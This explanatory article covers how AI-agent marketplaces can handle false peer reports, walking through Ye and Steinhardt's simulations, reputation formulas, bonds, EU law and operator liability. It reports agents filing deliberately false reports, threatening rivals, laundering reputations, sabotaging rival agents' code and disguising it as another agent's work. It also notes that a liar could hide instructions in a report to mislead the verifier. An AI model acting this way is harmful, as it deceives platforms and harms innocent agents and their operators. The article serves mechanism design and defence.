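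In the marketing and chatbot settings, the prompted agents filed modestly more false reports than good agents when told only to win aggressively. They matched the finetuned agents only when the prompt also included the hint about enforcement. In the fishery, even the mildest prompt produced far more false reports than finetuning did, and those reports removed most of the agents within three rounds. Agents told to be ruthless are thus a poor model of agents that became misaligned by accident.

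Nobody trained or told the finetuned agents to misuse reports, but in the chatbot setting they may have got the idea from their instructions. Agents in early trials rarely thought about reporting, so the researchers added a line asking all of them to consider how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Asking both questions together could suggest reporting an opponent to move up the leaderboard. However, good agents read the same line, and only the chatbot setting included it, so it can't explain the false reports in marketing.

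The pattern also appeared when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. False reports became more common when the researchers increased the harmful training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

Besides filing reports, a few bad agents threatened competitors in private messages or asked other agents to report a third party. A platform that penalizes only the agent that filed a report would miss the agent that asked for it.

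### Five rules for handling reports

The study compares Naive with four other rules. All five can remove an accused agent, but they differ in when the platform checks a report and what happens to the reporter if the report fails the check.

| Rule | When the platform checks | Effect of a rejected report on the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never | None, because the platform accepts every report |
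| Checked | After every report | None |
| Backfire | After every report | The platform removes the reporter |
| RepVote | When the reports against one agent carry enough weight | The reporter's later reports carry less weight |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | As in RepVote, but each rejection costs more than the one before |

The verifier is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model chosen because it takes little compute to run. It reads the rules, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason. Unlike GPT-5 mini, it can't see the accused agent's reasoning. The two models sometimes disagree, so a good agent can file an accurate report, have Qwen reject it and receive the same penalty as an agent that lied. Qwen confirms a report only if it finds a clear violation, not if it answers "uncertain".

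RepVote gives each agent a reporter reputation between 0 and 1:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed and f is the number it has rejected. The study sets α to 2 and β to 1, which treats a newcomer as if it had already filed three reports and been right twice. A newcomer's reputation therefore starts at 2/3, or about 0.67.

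When an agent files a report, the platform adds the agent's reputation to a running total against the accused. It checks the accused once the total reaches 0.67. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, but two agents with reputations of 0.4 must both report the accused. After the check, the platform updates the reputations of all the agents who contributed to the total and resets it.

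EscRepVote replaces f with a penalty that grows:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the first rejected report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table compares the two rules.

| Reporter's record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 rejected | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 rejected | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 9 confirmed, 1 rejected | 0.85 | 0.73 |
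| 5 confirmed, 5 rejected | 0.54 | 0.13 |

An agent with three rejections under EscRepVote can still trigger a check on its own, but only by reporting the same target in seven different rounds. Neither reputation rule removes an agent for lying, so a liar that otherwise follows the rules stays in the market but has less influence over which other agents get checked.

The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. The agents didn't know about the penalties and received no feedback on their reports, so they had almost no reason to become more honest. The reputation rules could help only by ignoring unreliable reporters, and Backfire could help only by removing them. Agents that knew the rules might lie less, or they might learn to game the rules.

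### Laundering a reputation

An agent can game a reputation system by filing enough accurate reports to keep its false ones credible, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. Under RepVote, an agent that files two accurate reports for every false one keeps a reputation of 0.67 indefinitely (for example, 20 confirmed and 10 rejected reports give 22/33). The agent can therefore keep triggering checks on innocent rivals, and the verifier will sometimes mistakenly remove one.

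A heavier but fixed penalty makes laundering harder but doesn't prevent it. If every rejected report counts three times, an agent whose reports are half false settles at a reputation of 0.25, but an agent that lies in fewer than one report in seven can keep its reputation above 0.67.

EscRepVote prevents laundering in the long run because the total penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of rejected reports, while credit for accurate reports grows only in proportion to their number. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if a fixed share of an agent's reports is false, however small, its reputation eventually falls towards zero. The next table, derived from their formulas, shows how many false reports an agent can file without its reputation dropping below 0.67, assuming that the verifier makes no mistakes and the agent files its accurate reports first.

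| Total reports filed | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 300 | 100 | 42 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 428 | 30 |

The proof applies equally to honest agents that make mistakes. Under EscRepVote, the agent that files 200 honest reports and is right 95% of the time has a reputation of 0.54, while the agent that invented all six of its reports has 0.03. The rule separates them clearly, but the honest agent can no longer trigger a check alone. If its errors are evenly spaced, it loses that ability with its sixth mistake, around its 120th report. After 1,000 reports its reputation is 0.20. A 15-round simulation is too short to show this problem, which would be serious on a real platform where the most active honest reporters file thousands of reports.

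A platform could count only each agent's last 100 reports. The honest agent would then have a reputation of about 0.68, just enough to trigger a check. But a liar could file 5 false reports per 100 indefinitely, because the formula treats a deliberate error rate of 5% the same as an honest one.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a similar problem with penalties for sellers. Their simulated platform receives only customer complaints, some of them mistaken, so a penalty proportional to complaints also hurts honest sellers. They estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints and penalize only the excess, which spared honest sellers completely in their tests. A similar rule for reporters would forgive rejected reports up to the rate typical of honest agents. This is untested for reporters, and it would let a careful liar use the same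 allowance.

Credibility earned on easy cases can also carry over to harder ones. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies systems that assign tasks to agents by reputation, with success at one skill counting towards another. In one test, an agent with no record on phone tasks was assigned them because of a single fabricated success at note-taking. RepVote's starting values give some protection against this, since one confirmed report raises a newcomer's score only from 0.67 to 0.75. But a platform should keep separate scores for different kinds of report, such as spam and fraud.

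An even simpler method is to open a new account. After one rejected report under EscRepVote, a newcomer has a reputation of 0.33 and needs six confirmed reports to get back to 0.67, which a new account has from the start. Agents couldn't do this in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations because nobody new could join. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyzes the economics of markets where agents have no persistent identity, and identifies when reputation alone fails and financial penalties can change an agent's incentives. One such penalty is the loss of a deposit if the platform rejects the agent's report.

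### How the rules performed

Ye and Steinhardt score each rule by normalized AUC (area under the curve). After every round, they plot the share of violators removed so far against the share of rule-abiding agents removed so far. They divide the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give over the same range. A score of 1 means the rule is no better than chance.

Suppose a rule ends up removing 60% of violators and 20% of rule-abiding agents, and the curve up to that point is a straight line. The area under it is ½ × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. Random removal would give ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the score is 3. A rule that removes only 6% of violators and 2% of the others also scores 3, because the score measures how selective a rule is and not how much misconduct it stops.

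| Setting | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
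| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Hinted to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

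Checking reports almost always helps, with Checked scoring higher than Naive in 11 of the 12 rows and the same, to two decimals, in the other. But against agents told to abuse reports, Checked scores only 1.34, 1.36 and 0.92, which is close to chance. This is probably because agents can keep filing reports without penalty, and each report is another opportunity for the verifier to make a mistake. If the verifier wrongly confirms 5% of false accusations and its errors are independent, an agent that accuses the same innocent rival once per round has a 40% chance of getting it removed within ten rounds. These low scores are the study's best evidence that verification isn't enough when false reports carry no penalty.

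Backfire scores highest in all three settings when agents are told to abuse reports, reaching 6.83 in the chatbot setting. These agents constantly file false reports, so the platform soon removes them. But against finetuned agents in the chatbot setting, Backfire scores 0.72, the lowest result in the table. It punishes an honest mistake as severely as a lie. If the verifier rejects 10% of an honest agent's reports, whether through the agent's error or the verifier's, an agent that files one report per round has a 65% chance of being removed within ten rounds.

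The scoring method may also make Backfire look worse than it is. An agent is counted as a violator for the whole run if GPT-5 mini found a clear violation in any round. It is unclear whether GPT-5 mini treated a false report as a violation in itself. If it did not, removing an agent that lied but otherwise followed the rules would count as a mistake.

EscRepVote comes first or second in 11 of the 12 rows and third in the other, where it trails second place by 0.01. Its lowest score is 1.77, well above chance. In the marketing setting with agents told to win, EscRepVote and Backfire removed about the same share of violators, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of rule-abiding agents. EscRepVote is therefore the safest of the five for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it has.

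Penalties help less when false reports are rare. Checked scores best in both the marketing and chatbot settings when agents are told to win but not to abuse reports. A platform could reasonably start by checking every report and add reporter reputations only if it finds many are false.

Reputation can also reduce the number of tokens used for checking. EscRepVote's verifier used fewer tokens than Checked's in 8 of the 12 rows. Across all 12, the difference ranged from 37% fewer to 71% more. The increases may be because more agents survived and kept filing reports.

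The smaller gaps in the table are not reliable. Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with only four random seeds to test different values of k. With k unchanged at 3, its score was 3.40 instead of 2.76 against finetuned marketing agents, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 against chatbot agents told to win. These changes are larger than many of the differences between the rules. The gap between 6.83 and 0.72 for Backfire is much harder to attribute to chance.

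The same test only weakly supports k = 3. That value was best in six of nine settings, and k = 1 was never best, but 5 or 7 was best in the other three, with no obvious pattern.

### Applying the results to real markets

The simulated markets had far more bad agents than a typical real market probably has. If the curve is straight, EscRepVote's score of 2.76 means that a violator is 2.76 times as likely to be removed as a rule-abiding agent. If half of all agents are violators, 73% of those removed are violators. If only 10% are violators and the ratio stays the same, 23% of those removed are. The ratio might improve with fewer liars in the market or a better verifier than Qwen3-0.6B, but a score well above 1 doesn't by itself justify automatic removal.

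The study also divides agents into good and bad, whereas a real agent might report honestly except when it risks losing its largest customer. The study tests only one sanction, removal. A warning or a temporary limit would do less harm when the verifier is wrong, but might be a weaker deterrent. None of the bad agents deliberately attacked the verifier, which would be an obvious target because it reads text the reporter wrote. A sophisticated liar could write a reason designed to mislead the verifier, or hide instructions in the report.

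Other models might behave differently, since even the willingness to report varies widely between models. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked alongside a teammate that cheated. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in at least 90% of its final reports and Claude Sonnet in 87%, while the other models did so in 0–20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made no statistically significant difference overall. A market of Claude agents would therefore probably produce many more reports than a market of the other models, and a penalty tuned for one market could work badly in the other.

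Newer models may also treat rivals differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to convert the same program into three different languages, without knowing about each other. All the tested models began to sabotage their rivals, but 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or not at all. Some agents disguised their malicious code as another agent's work. The experiment had no reporting system, but with one, a third agent that found the code could have accused the wrong agent in good faith.

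No other research group appears to have published a replication of Ye and Steinhardt's experiment. NYU Shanghai's *The Good, the Bad, and the Undecided* describes a project on peer reporting and reputation in societies of language-model agents but gives no results. Several other experiments test parts of the problem.

Some experiments suggest that capable agents can resist false accusations even without a formal penalty. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), two colluding agents cheated everyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models tested, the other agents still did better than the colluders because they compared public accusations and discounted inconsistent ones. But agents in a simulation by the startup Emergence accepted false information from other agents without verifying it and voted to "kill" one of their peers, according to *AI agents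 lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026).

Agents may also use penalties badly when they can impose them directly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which four players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised human players' final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered language models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The models that most often punished generous players started doing so in the first round, before anyone had a punishment to avenge, so retaliation can't fully explain their behavior. The result supports having a verifier check a report before anyone is punished.

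*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a complaints system that penalizes false complaints. Eighteen agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 produced and bartered goods for 200 rounds, and an agent could cheat by taking goods without delivering its own. The researchers added programmed cheaters after rounds 50, 100 and 150. In one version of the market, a victim could spend 1 point to file a complaint. If a check of the trading records confirmed the complaint, the cheater lost 5 points and the victim received 3. Otherwise, the complainant was fined 2.

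If the fee isn't refunded, a successful complaint earns 2 points and a failed one loses 3, so filing gains points on average whenever the chance of success is above 60%. A real victim's chance should easily have been higher than that, since the records showed who had failed to deliver. Yet the agents rarely used the system. Ng and Shen attribute this to the fee and the risk of a fine. Honest agents ended with 852 points on average, compared with 1,209 in a market with no complaints system.

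That comparison is weaker than it looks because the market with complaints was already 35% behind after the first 50 rounds, before the programmed cheaters arrived, and the researchers ran each version only once. The most successful version, with 1,556 points, let two agents prevent cheating by handing their trade to a neutral mediator.

In another test, Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheaters in the mediated market with language models instructed to do damage. Crude lies had little effect because other agents could check them against the trading records. The most harmful attack used messages that described a real trade but invented a motive for it, such as a partner saving its best offers for someone else. Agents could confirm the trade but not the motive. Together with a flood of fake trade proposals, these messages reduced honest agents' points by 13.3%. However, the crudest attack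 had raised their points by 14%, so a change of that size in a single run may be due to chance.

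## Choosing the penalty and who bears it

Ye and Steinhardt simulated two penalties for reporters. Backfire removed a reporter after one rejected report, and EscRepVote gave a reporter's later reports less weight. A real platform can also decide whether the penalty falls on the agent or on its operator, which matters because an operator can replace an agent in seconds.

Suppose the platform opens message 7 and finds a delivery notice, so B-207's report about Lumen Lamps was false. The agent may have confused two orders, made up the offer, or lied to help Harbour Hotels in its refund dispute. The right penalty depends on which of these the platform can establish. The table lists proposed penalties for each finding, but nobody has tested this scheme among AI agents. "Standing" means an agent's general reputation in the market, such as the score that decides its place in search results.

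| Penalty | What it deters | Cost to an honest reporter that errs | Finding it should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Carelessness, if the operator reads its messages | A few minutes of the operator's time | One report with a material statement that nothing supports |
| Lower priority for later reports | Floods of weak reports | Its true reports wait longer | A high share of rejected reports, whatever the cause |
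| Suspension of the right to report | Repeated junk, and lies that need several attempts | It can't report real violations | Frequent baseless reports after a warning, or one proven lie |
| Loss of a bond | Lies that would gain less than the bond puts at risk | The whole bond, if every rejection forfeits it | Bad faith in that report |
| Loss of standing | Lies by established agents | Lost sales | A statement that the agent or its operator knew to be untrue |
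| Removal | Lies by agents with a business to lose | That business | Repeated or coordinated lies, with a person making the decision |

A platform can move an agent's reports down the queue because 60% of its recent ones failed, without investigating why. It should take money or customers from the agent's operator only after a separate case has found bad faith.

If a suspension stops Harbour Hotels from reporting anyone for 30 days, a dishonest seller can cheat it with less risk. The platform should therefore still accept a suspended agent's tips about its own orders if they point to a record the platform holds, because it can check such a tip by reading one message.

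Loss of standing has a different drawback, which is that deducting points for a false report makes a seller's score a worse guide to deliveries. Buyers use the score to predict whether their lamps will arrive, and a seller that lies about rivals may still deliver on time. Buyers would learn more from a visible note about the false report than from a lower score.

### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

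EU law already has a model for suspension. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop handling that sender's notices for a "reasonable period". In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the preamble defines a notice as manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is unfounded "without any substantive analysis".

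The platform has to judge each case individually and weigh at least four factors: the number of manifestly unfounded notices in a given period, their share of all the sender's notices, how serious the misuse and its consequences are, and the sender's intention where the platform can identify it. The share matters because a platform that counted only rejections could suspend an honest agent with ten in 200 reports and spare a dishonest one with six in six. The Act sets no threshold for the number or the share. It also doesn't require bad intent, so a platform can suspend a sender whose motives remain unclear.

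Under the Act, a pattern in a reporter's conduct can be enough for it to lose access to the reporting system, but making it pay the platform's costs requires a specific finding. If a reporter challenges a platform's decision before an independent dispute settlement body and loses, it doesn't have to pay those costs unless the body finds that it "manifestly acted in bad faith".

Several of the platforms' procedural duties would suit a market of agents. A platform's terms must explain its policy, give examples of the facts it considers and state how long suspensions last. Its warning must give reasons and explain how to contest a suspension. The platform must also publish how many senders it has suspended for unfounded notices, which would help outsiders notice if it were silencing its critics.

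Article 23 would do little against a careful liar. If B-207 had invented an email from Lumen with a plausible sender and date, a layperson could not dismiss the report at a glance, so it would not be manifestly unfounded. A single lie, however damaging, is not "frequent" either. The rule covers only notices about illegal content and users' complaints about the platform's decisions, and most small platforms are exempt. A marketplace that wants similar protection against bad-faith reports under its own rules has to write it into its terms, which the Act allows.

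The rule applies to "individuals or entities", and an AI agent is legally neither. The natural reading is that an agent's notices count as its operator's, in which case a suspension would cover all of the operator's agents.

Article 23 appears unchanged since the EU adopted it in 2022. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, and a correction from March 2026 does not affect the English version. The Commission has since proposed two related laws, and neither seems to alter the article. One is the KIDS Act, on child safety, which the Commission presented as a separate regulation instead of revising existing ones, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* The other would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

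### What a bond does to honest and dishonest reporters

A bond is a deposit that the reporter loses if the platform rejects its report. The reporter's expected result is

p × (G + r) − (1 − p) × b

where p is the chance that the verifier upholds the report, G is the reporter's private gain if that happens, r is any reward for an upheld report and b is the bond. Suppose a saboteur would gain $50 if the platform suspended its rival, and the verifier wrongly upholds 10% of false reports. An honest reporter has no private gain, and the verifier upholds 90% of true reports.

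| Expected result in dollars | Saboteur | Honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| No bond and no reward | +5 | 0 |
| Bond of 10 | −4 | −1 |
| Bond of 10 and reward of 5 | −3.5 | +3.5 |

With a bond of $10, the saboteur expects 0.1 × $50 − 0.9 × $10 = −$4, so it doesn't report. But the honest reporter expects to lose $1, so it doesn't report either. Adding a $5 reward for upheld reports makes reporting worthwhile for the honest reporter and barely helps the saboteur, because the honest reporter collects the reward nine times as often.

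If honest agents file 100 reports, the platform pays out $450 in rewards and keeps $100 in lost bonds, leaving $350 to fund. It could take this from fines on the violators, but it would then profit from finding violations. The sizes of the bond and reward also determine how sure a reporter needs to be. An agent with no private interest should file only if its chance of success is above 10 / (10 + 5), or 67%, so an agent with a reasonable but weaker suspicion will not report.

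### Worse verifiers and richer saboteurs

How well bonds work depends heavily on the verifier's accuracy. The next table keeps the $10 bond and the $5 reward but raises the verifier's error rate, which is the same for true and false reports.

| Verifier's error rate | Honest reporter | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| 20% | +2 | +3 |
| 30% | +0.5 | +9.5 |
| 40% | −1 | +16 |

Sabotage starts to pay at an error rate of about 15%, and honest reporting stops paying at 33%. Above that rate, only saboteurs have a reason to file. A larger bond can help up to a point. At a 20% error rate, any bond between $13.75 and $20 keeps saboteurs out and honest reporters in. At 30%, no bond does both unless the platform also raises the reward. With an error rate of e, a workable bond exists only if

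r > e² × G / (1 − 2e)

For a gain of $50, the reward must exceed $0.63 at an error rate of 10%, $11.25 at 30% and $40 at 40%. Rewards that large would attract agents that file for the money, as curl's bounty did. A platform with a poor verifier should improve the verifier before introducing bonds.

Differences in wealth cause another problem. Suppose a large seller would gain $500 from a rival's suspension. With a 10% error rate, a $5 reward and a $10 bond, the seller would earn an average of $41.50 from a false report. The bond would have to exceed $56 to deter the seller, but then an honest reporter would lose money on average, and a shop with $60 in its account could have only one report pending at a time.

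The platform can set each reporter's bond according to its interest in the outcome. A direct competitor might deposit $60 and a customer $10, since a customer rarely gains from a seller's removal. The platform could also set the bond as a share of the operator's turnover, but a saboteur could then file through a small affiliate to lower the bond.

Taking the bond only for bad faith is a bigger improvement. Suppose the bond is $20 and there is no reward. After rejecting a report, the platform examines the reporter's records. It detects half of the lies and wrongly finds bad faith in 5% of honest mistakes. The saboteur still expects 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = −4, but the honest reporter's expected loss falls from $1 to 10 cents. This requires a second investigation after each rejection, though the platform could limit these to reports by competitors and a random sample of the rest.

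### A bond proposal for agent registries

One participant in the forum thread *ERC-8004* has suggested a bond system for AI agents. The thread is about a standard for registering agents and recording their work on the Ethereum blockchain, and the proposal is not part of that standard.

Under this proposal, an agent files an incident report by naming the accused agent, choosing a reason code (such as "non-responsive" or "malicious behavior") and depositing a small bond. It can also link to evidence stored elsewhere. The accused agent then has a short time to challenge the report by depositing its own bond. If it doesn't, the report becomes a public mark against it and the reporter gets its bond back. If it does, an outside arbitration service decides the dispute and the winner takes both bonds. The post leaves open the size of the bonds, the length of the challenge period and who pays the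 arbitrator.

The main weakness is that nobody checks an unchallenged report. Suppose both bonds are $10, the arbitrator errs in 10% of cases and a public mark on a rival is worth $50 to the saboteur. If the rival challenges the report, the saboteur loses $3 on average (0.1 × $60 − 0.9 × $10 = −$3). If the rival misses the deadline, the saboteur gains $50 with no risk. Sabotage becomes profitable once about 6% of accused agents fail to respond, and operators that don't monitor their agents closely could easily exceed that share. The platform should review the evidence even when the accused agent doesn't respond.

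The counter-bond also favours the richer side. If a rival files 20 reports about Lumen in one afternoon, Lumen's operator must post $200 before the deadline or accept 20 public marks. The rival also risks $200, but it chose the timing and may have more money.

An honest reporter has little to gain either. A guilty agent that expects to lose before the arbitrator will usually let the report stand, so the reporter gets back only its own $10. The reporter earns the extra bond mainly when a guilty agent contests the report in the hope that the arbitrator will make a mistake. If the arbitrator wrongly sides with the accused agent, the reporter loses its bond, however good its grounds were. The post presents this as an advantage, since "there's a cost to being wrong", but it is a poor fit for rules that protect good-faith mistakes.

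### Escalating sanctions and faulty agents

A platform can reserve its harsher penalties for repeated or serious abuse. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes such a system for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Sanctions start with warnings and rise to limits on activity, suspension of privileges and finally a ban. Violations carry different weights, from low for poor content to high for coordinated manipulation or abuse of the system.

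Johnson gives no numbers, but a marketplace could use a points system. It might give 1 point for a report with an unsupported statement, 4 for a proven lie and 8 for organising false reports by several agents. An operator could get a warning at 1 point, a daily limit on reports at 4 and a suspension at 8, with points expiring after 90 days. An agent that twice invented a detail would receive only warnings, while the organiser of a false campaign would immediately lose the right to report.

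Under the protocol, an agent that disputes an entry in the knowledge base gains reputation if the community retracts the entry and loses some if the community rejects the dispute. An agent loses more reputation for an unfounded urgent report, because urgent reports can hide an entry from the public before a full review. That difference is sensible, since a false report does more harm when the platform acts on it before checking it. However, Johnson calls every rejected dispute "frivolous", so an agent that had good evidence but was unlucky with its panel loses as much reputation as one that was harassing the entry's author.

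In Johnson's scheme, an agent that submits duplicates, garbled text or random votes because of a software bug goes into quarantine instead of moving up the ladder of sanctions. Its votes count for less, and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Its operator can also request quarantine by declaring a fault. The quarantine has a time limit, after which an unrepaired agent faces the ordinary sanctions, so an operator can't use a bug as a permanent excuse.

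It can be hard to tell a fault from an attack. Johnson treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of hostile intent. But language models often fail systematically, so a repeated misreading of rule 6.2 can look like a deliberate campaign. The platform could test the agent on 50 old cases with known outcomes and unfamiliar sellers. If it makes the same mistake about these sellers, a fault is the likelier explanation. Repeating the test before the agent leaves quarantine can show whether the operator's repair worked.

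Johnson argues that sanctions deter attentive operators and agents with memory, and contain agents that keep no memory between sessions. Containment works even if the agent never learns of it. Suppose a faulty agent files 1,000 false reports an hour and the verifier wrongly confirms 5% of them. Those reports harm 50 innocent agents an hour. A limit of ten reports a day would reduce that to an average of one every two days. The platform has to enforce the limit in its own software, because the agent may not remember it.

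There is no evidence yet that this ladder works. Johnson simulated 100 scripted agents over 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios, and no agent accumulated enough violations to receive a sanction. Switching the sanctions off gave identical results. The paper nevertheless reports that 3.3% of honest and faulty agents were sanctioned in one scenario and 6.8% in the other, which is hard to reconcile with no agent having qualified for a sanction.

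### When a new name is cheap

An operator can avoid a penalty attached to an agent's name by registering the agent again under a new name, copying it, or deleting its memory and presenting it as new. Johnson acknowledges that one operator could create thousands of agent identities at almost no cost.

Economists first studied this problem among people. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled an online community in which strangers meet in pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see each pseudonym's past actions.

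A community can trust newcomers and punish only cheaters if names are permanent. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can take a new name and be trusted again as a newcomer. The community can deter this by distrusting newcomers. When established members cheat each newcomer once, the newcomer gets a payoff of −1 instead of 1. A player that cheats and changes its name then gains 1 from cheating and loses 2 as a newcomer, so it should expect to end up worse off unless it is likely to leave the community first. However, honest newcomers also bear this loss. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation than this one.

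For a reporting regime, the result implies a limit on penalties. A penalty attached only to a name can cost its owner no more than

the value of what the name has earned above a newcomer's position + the cost of a new name

An established seller with years of good reviews has a lot to lose if its account is penalized. But when an operator creates a new account just to accuse a competitor, a harsher penalty on that account makes no difference because the operator will abandon it.

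The platform can therefore give newcomers less to abuse. AgentGate, a system that requires AI agents to deposit a bond before high-impact actions, originally set the same bond limit for new and established identities. When nine agents attacked it in a March 2026 test, one team completed 48 clean transactions and could still deposit no more than an identity created five seconds earlier, according to its developer, Selfradiance (2026), in *The Loop*. The developer then limited new identities to bonds of $1 and established ones to $5. One finding of malicious conduct sends an agent back to the lowest level, and it can't climb again because promotion requires a record with no such findings. A new identity would start at the same level but could still be promoted, so an agent that has been caught benefits from changing identities.

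In later tests, the rules worked as intended on the two lower levels. However, the developer ran those tests and lowered the number of independent confirmations needed for promotion from five to two because the test teams had only three members. AgentGate's bonds also cover an agent's actions, not its reports. If the same idea were applied to reports, a new agent's accusation could lead to a check or a warning, but not to a suspension unless the platform had confirmed the evidence itself.

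Another option is to charge an entry fee for each new account. Friedman and Resnick point out that an entry fee makes it safe to trust newcomers but excludes people who would gain little from joining. An account also pays the fee only once, however many false reports it files, whereas the total it must post in bonds rises with each report. If each false report is worth $5 on average to a saboteur, a $30 fee deters it from creating an account to file one. If it can file 20 before the platform checks any, they are worth $100 and the fee no longer deters it. A platform that relies on entry fees should therefore also limit how many unchecked reports a new account can have.

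Upgrading an agent's model can have a similar effect to giving the agent a new name. *ERC-8259*, a draft for a registry of warnings about AI agents, lists false reports among the ways to attack the registry. In the online discussion of the draft, one participant suggests, for simplicity, that every upgraded model should start with a new reputation. The draft's author warns that an upgraded agent may behave differently from the version that earned the score, and considers letting the new version inherit only part of it. Both ideas make sense for predicting behaviour, but a complete reset would also let an operator erase a bad record by changing models. The platform could reset its estimate of the agent's accuracy and keep any penalty with the operator.

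### Making the operator answerable

As an alternative to fees, Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An issuer checks the applicant's identity and provides a pseudonym, so the community never learns the person's name but can still exclude that person permanently. For AI agents, the issuer would have to give the identifier to the operator, because the number of agents has no natural limit.

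Large marketplaces that serve EU consumers already have much of the information they would need. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act requires them to collect each trader's name, address, identity document, payment account and any trade register number before it can sell. A seller that returns under a new account name will often use the same bank account. The article doesn't cover buyers such as Harbour Hotels, so the platform would have to ask for similar details before letting their agents file reports with serious consequences. An operator can still set up a new company, but this takes more time and money than opening a new account, and rules on common ownership can link some of these companies.

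Counting abuse by operator rather than by agent can greatly reduce the number of lies an operator can tell. If the platform suspends each agent at its third proven lie, an operator with 20 agents can tell 60 lies before all of them are suspended, compared with three if the platform counts the agents together. But a large operator with 500 honest agents will also have more bad reports than a small one, so the platform should consider the share of an operator's reports that are bad as well as their number, as Article 23 does.

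Suspending all of an operator's agents for one agent's fault can be excessive. If a faulty update affects B-207 but Harbour Hotels' other 19 agents run on different software, the platform should suspend only B-207 and any copies of it. It should extend the suspension to the operator if the operator knew about the lie, or if another of its agents does the same thing after a warning. The operator should always pay any financial penalty, since an agent's balance is money the operator gave it.

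Compensation is separate from deterrence. Suppose the platform hides Lumen's best-selling listing for 48 hours because of B-207's lie, and Lumen loses $180 in profit. A forfeited $20 bond covers a ninth of that. The Digital Services Act leaves claims for damages to other EU and national laws, but a marketplace can require operators to agree, when they register, to pay for proven losses caused by bad-faith reports. It should not automatically give forfeited bonds to the accused agent, because a seller could then post listings that look like violations, wait for reports and collect the bonds.

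If B-207 made an honest mistake, neither side deserves to bear Lumen's loss. The platform is the best candidate to bear it, because it benefits from reports and decided to hide the listing before it had finished checking. It could refund Lumen's fees for the time the listing was hidden. Having to do so would also give the platform a reason to open message 7 before it acts.

An operator may not be able to repair its agent. Harbour Hotels probably rents B-207 from a software company, and a hotel can't retrain a language model. Penalizing the hotel still has some effect, because it can switch suppliers or claim the money back under its contract. But if 50 hotels used the same agent and an update made it file the same false report for all of them, penalizing every hotel would punish customers for their supplier's mistake. The platform should instead quarantine that version of the agent, notify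 the supplier, and penalize only the hotels that keep using it for reports after they learn about the fault.

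## Keeping honest reporters willing to report

Penalties for bad reports are of little use if agents don't report at all. That happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Investigators had a language model search about 1,300 transcripts, from roughly 1,200 agents, for signs that an agent had considered alerting people to what the others were doing. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three to six agents had considered it, and none had done it.

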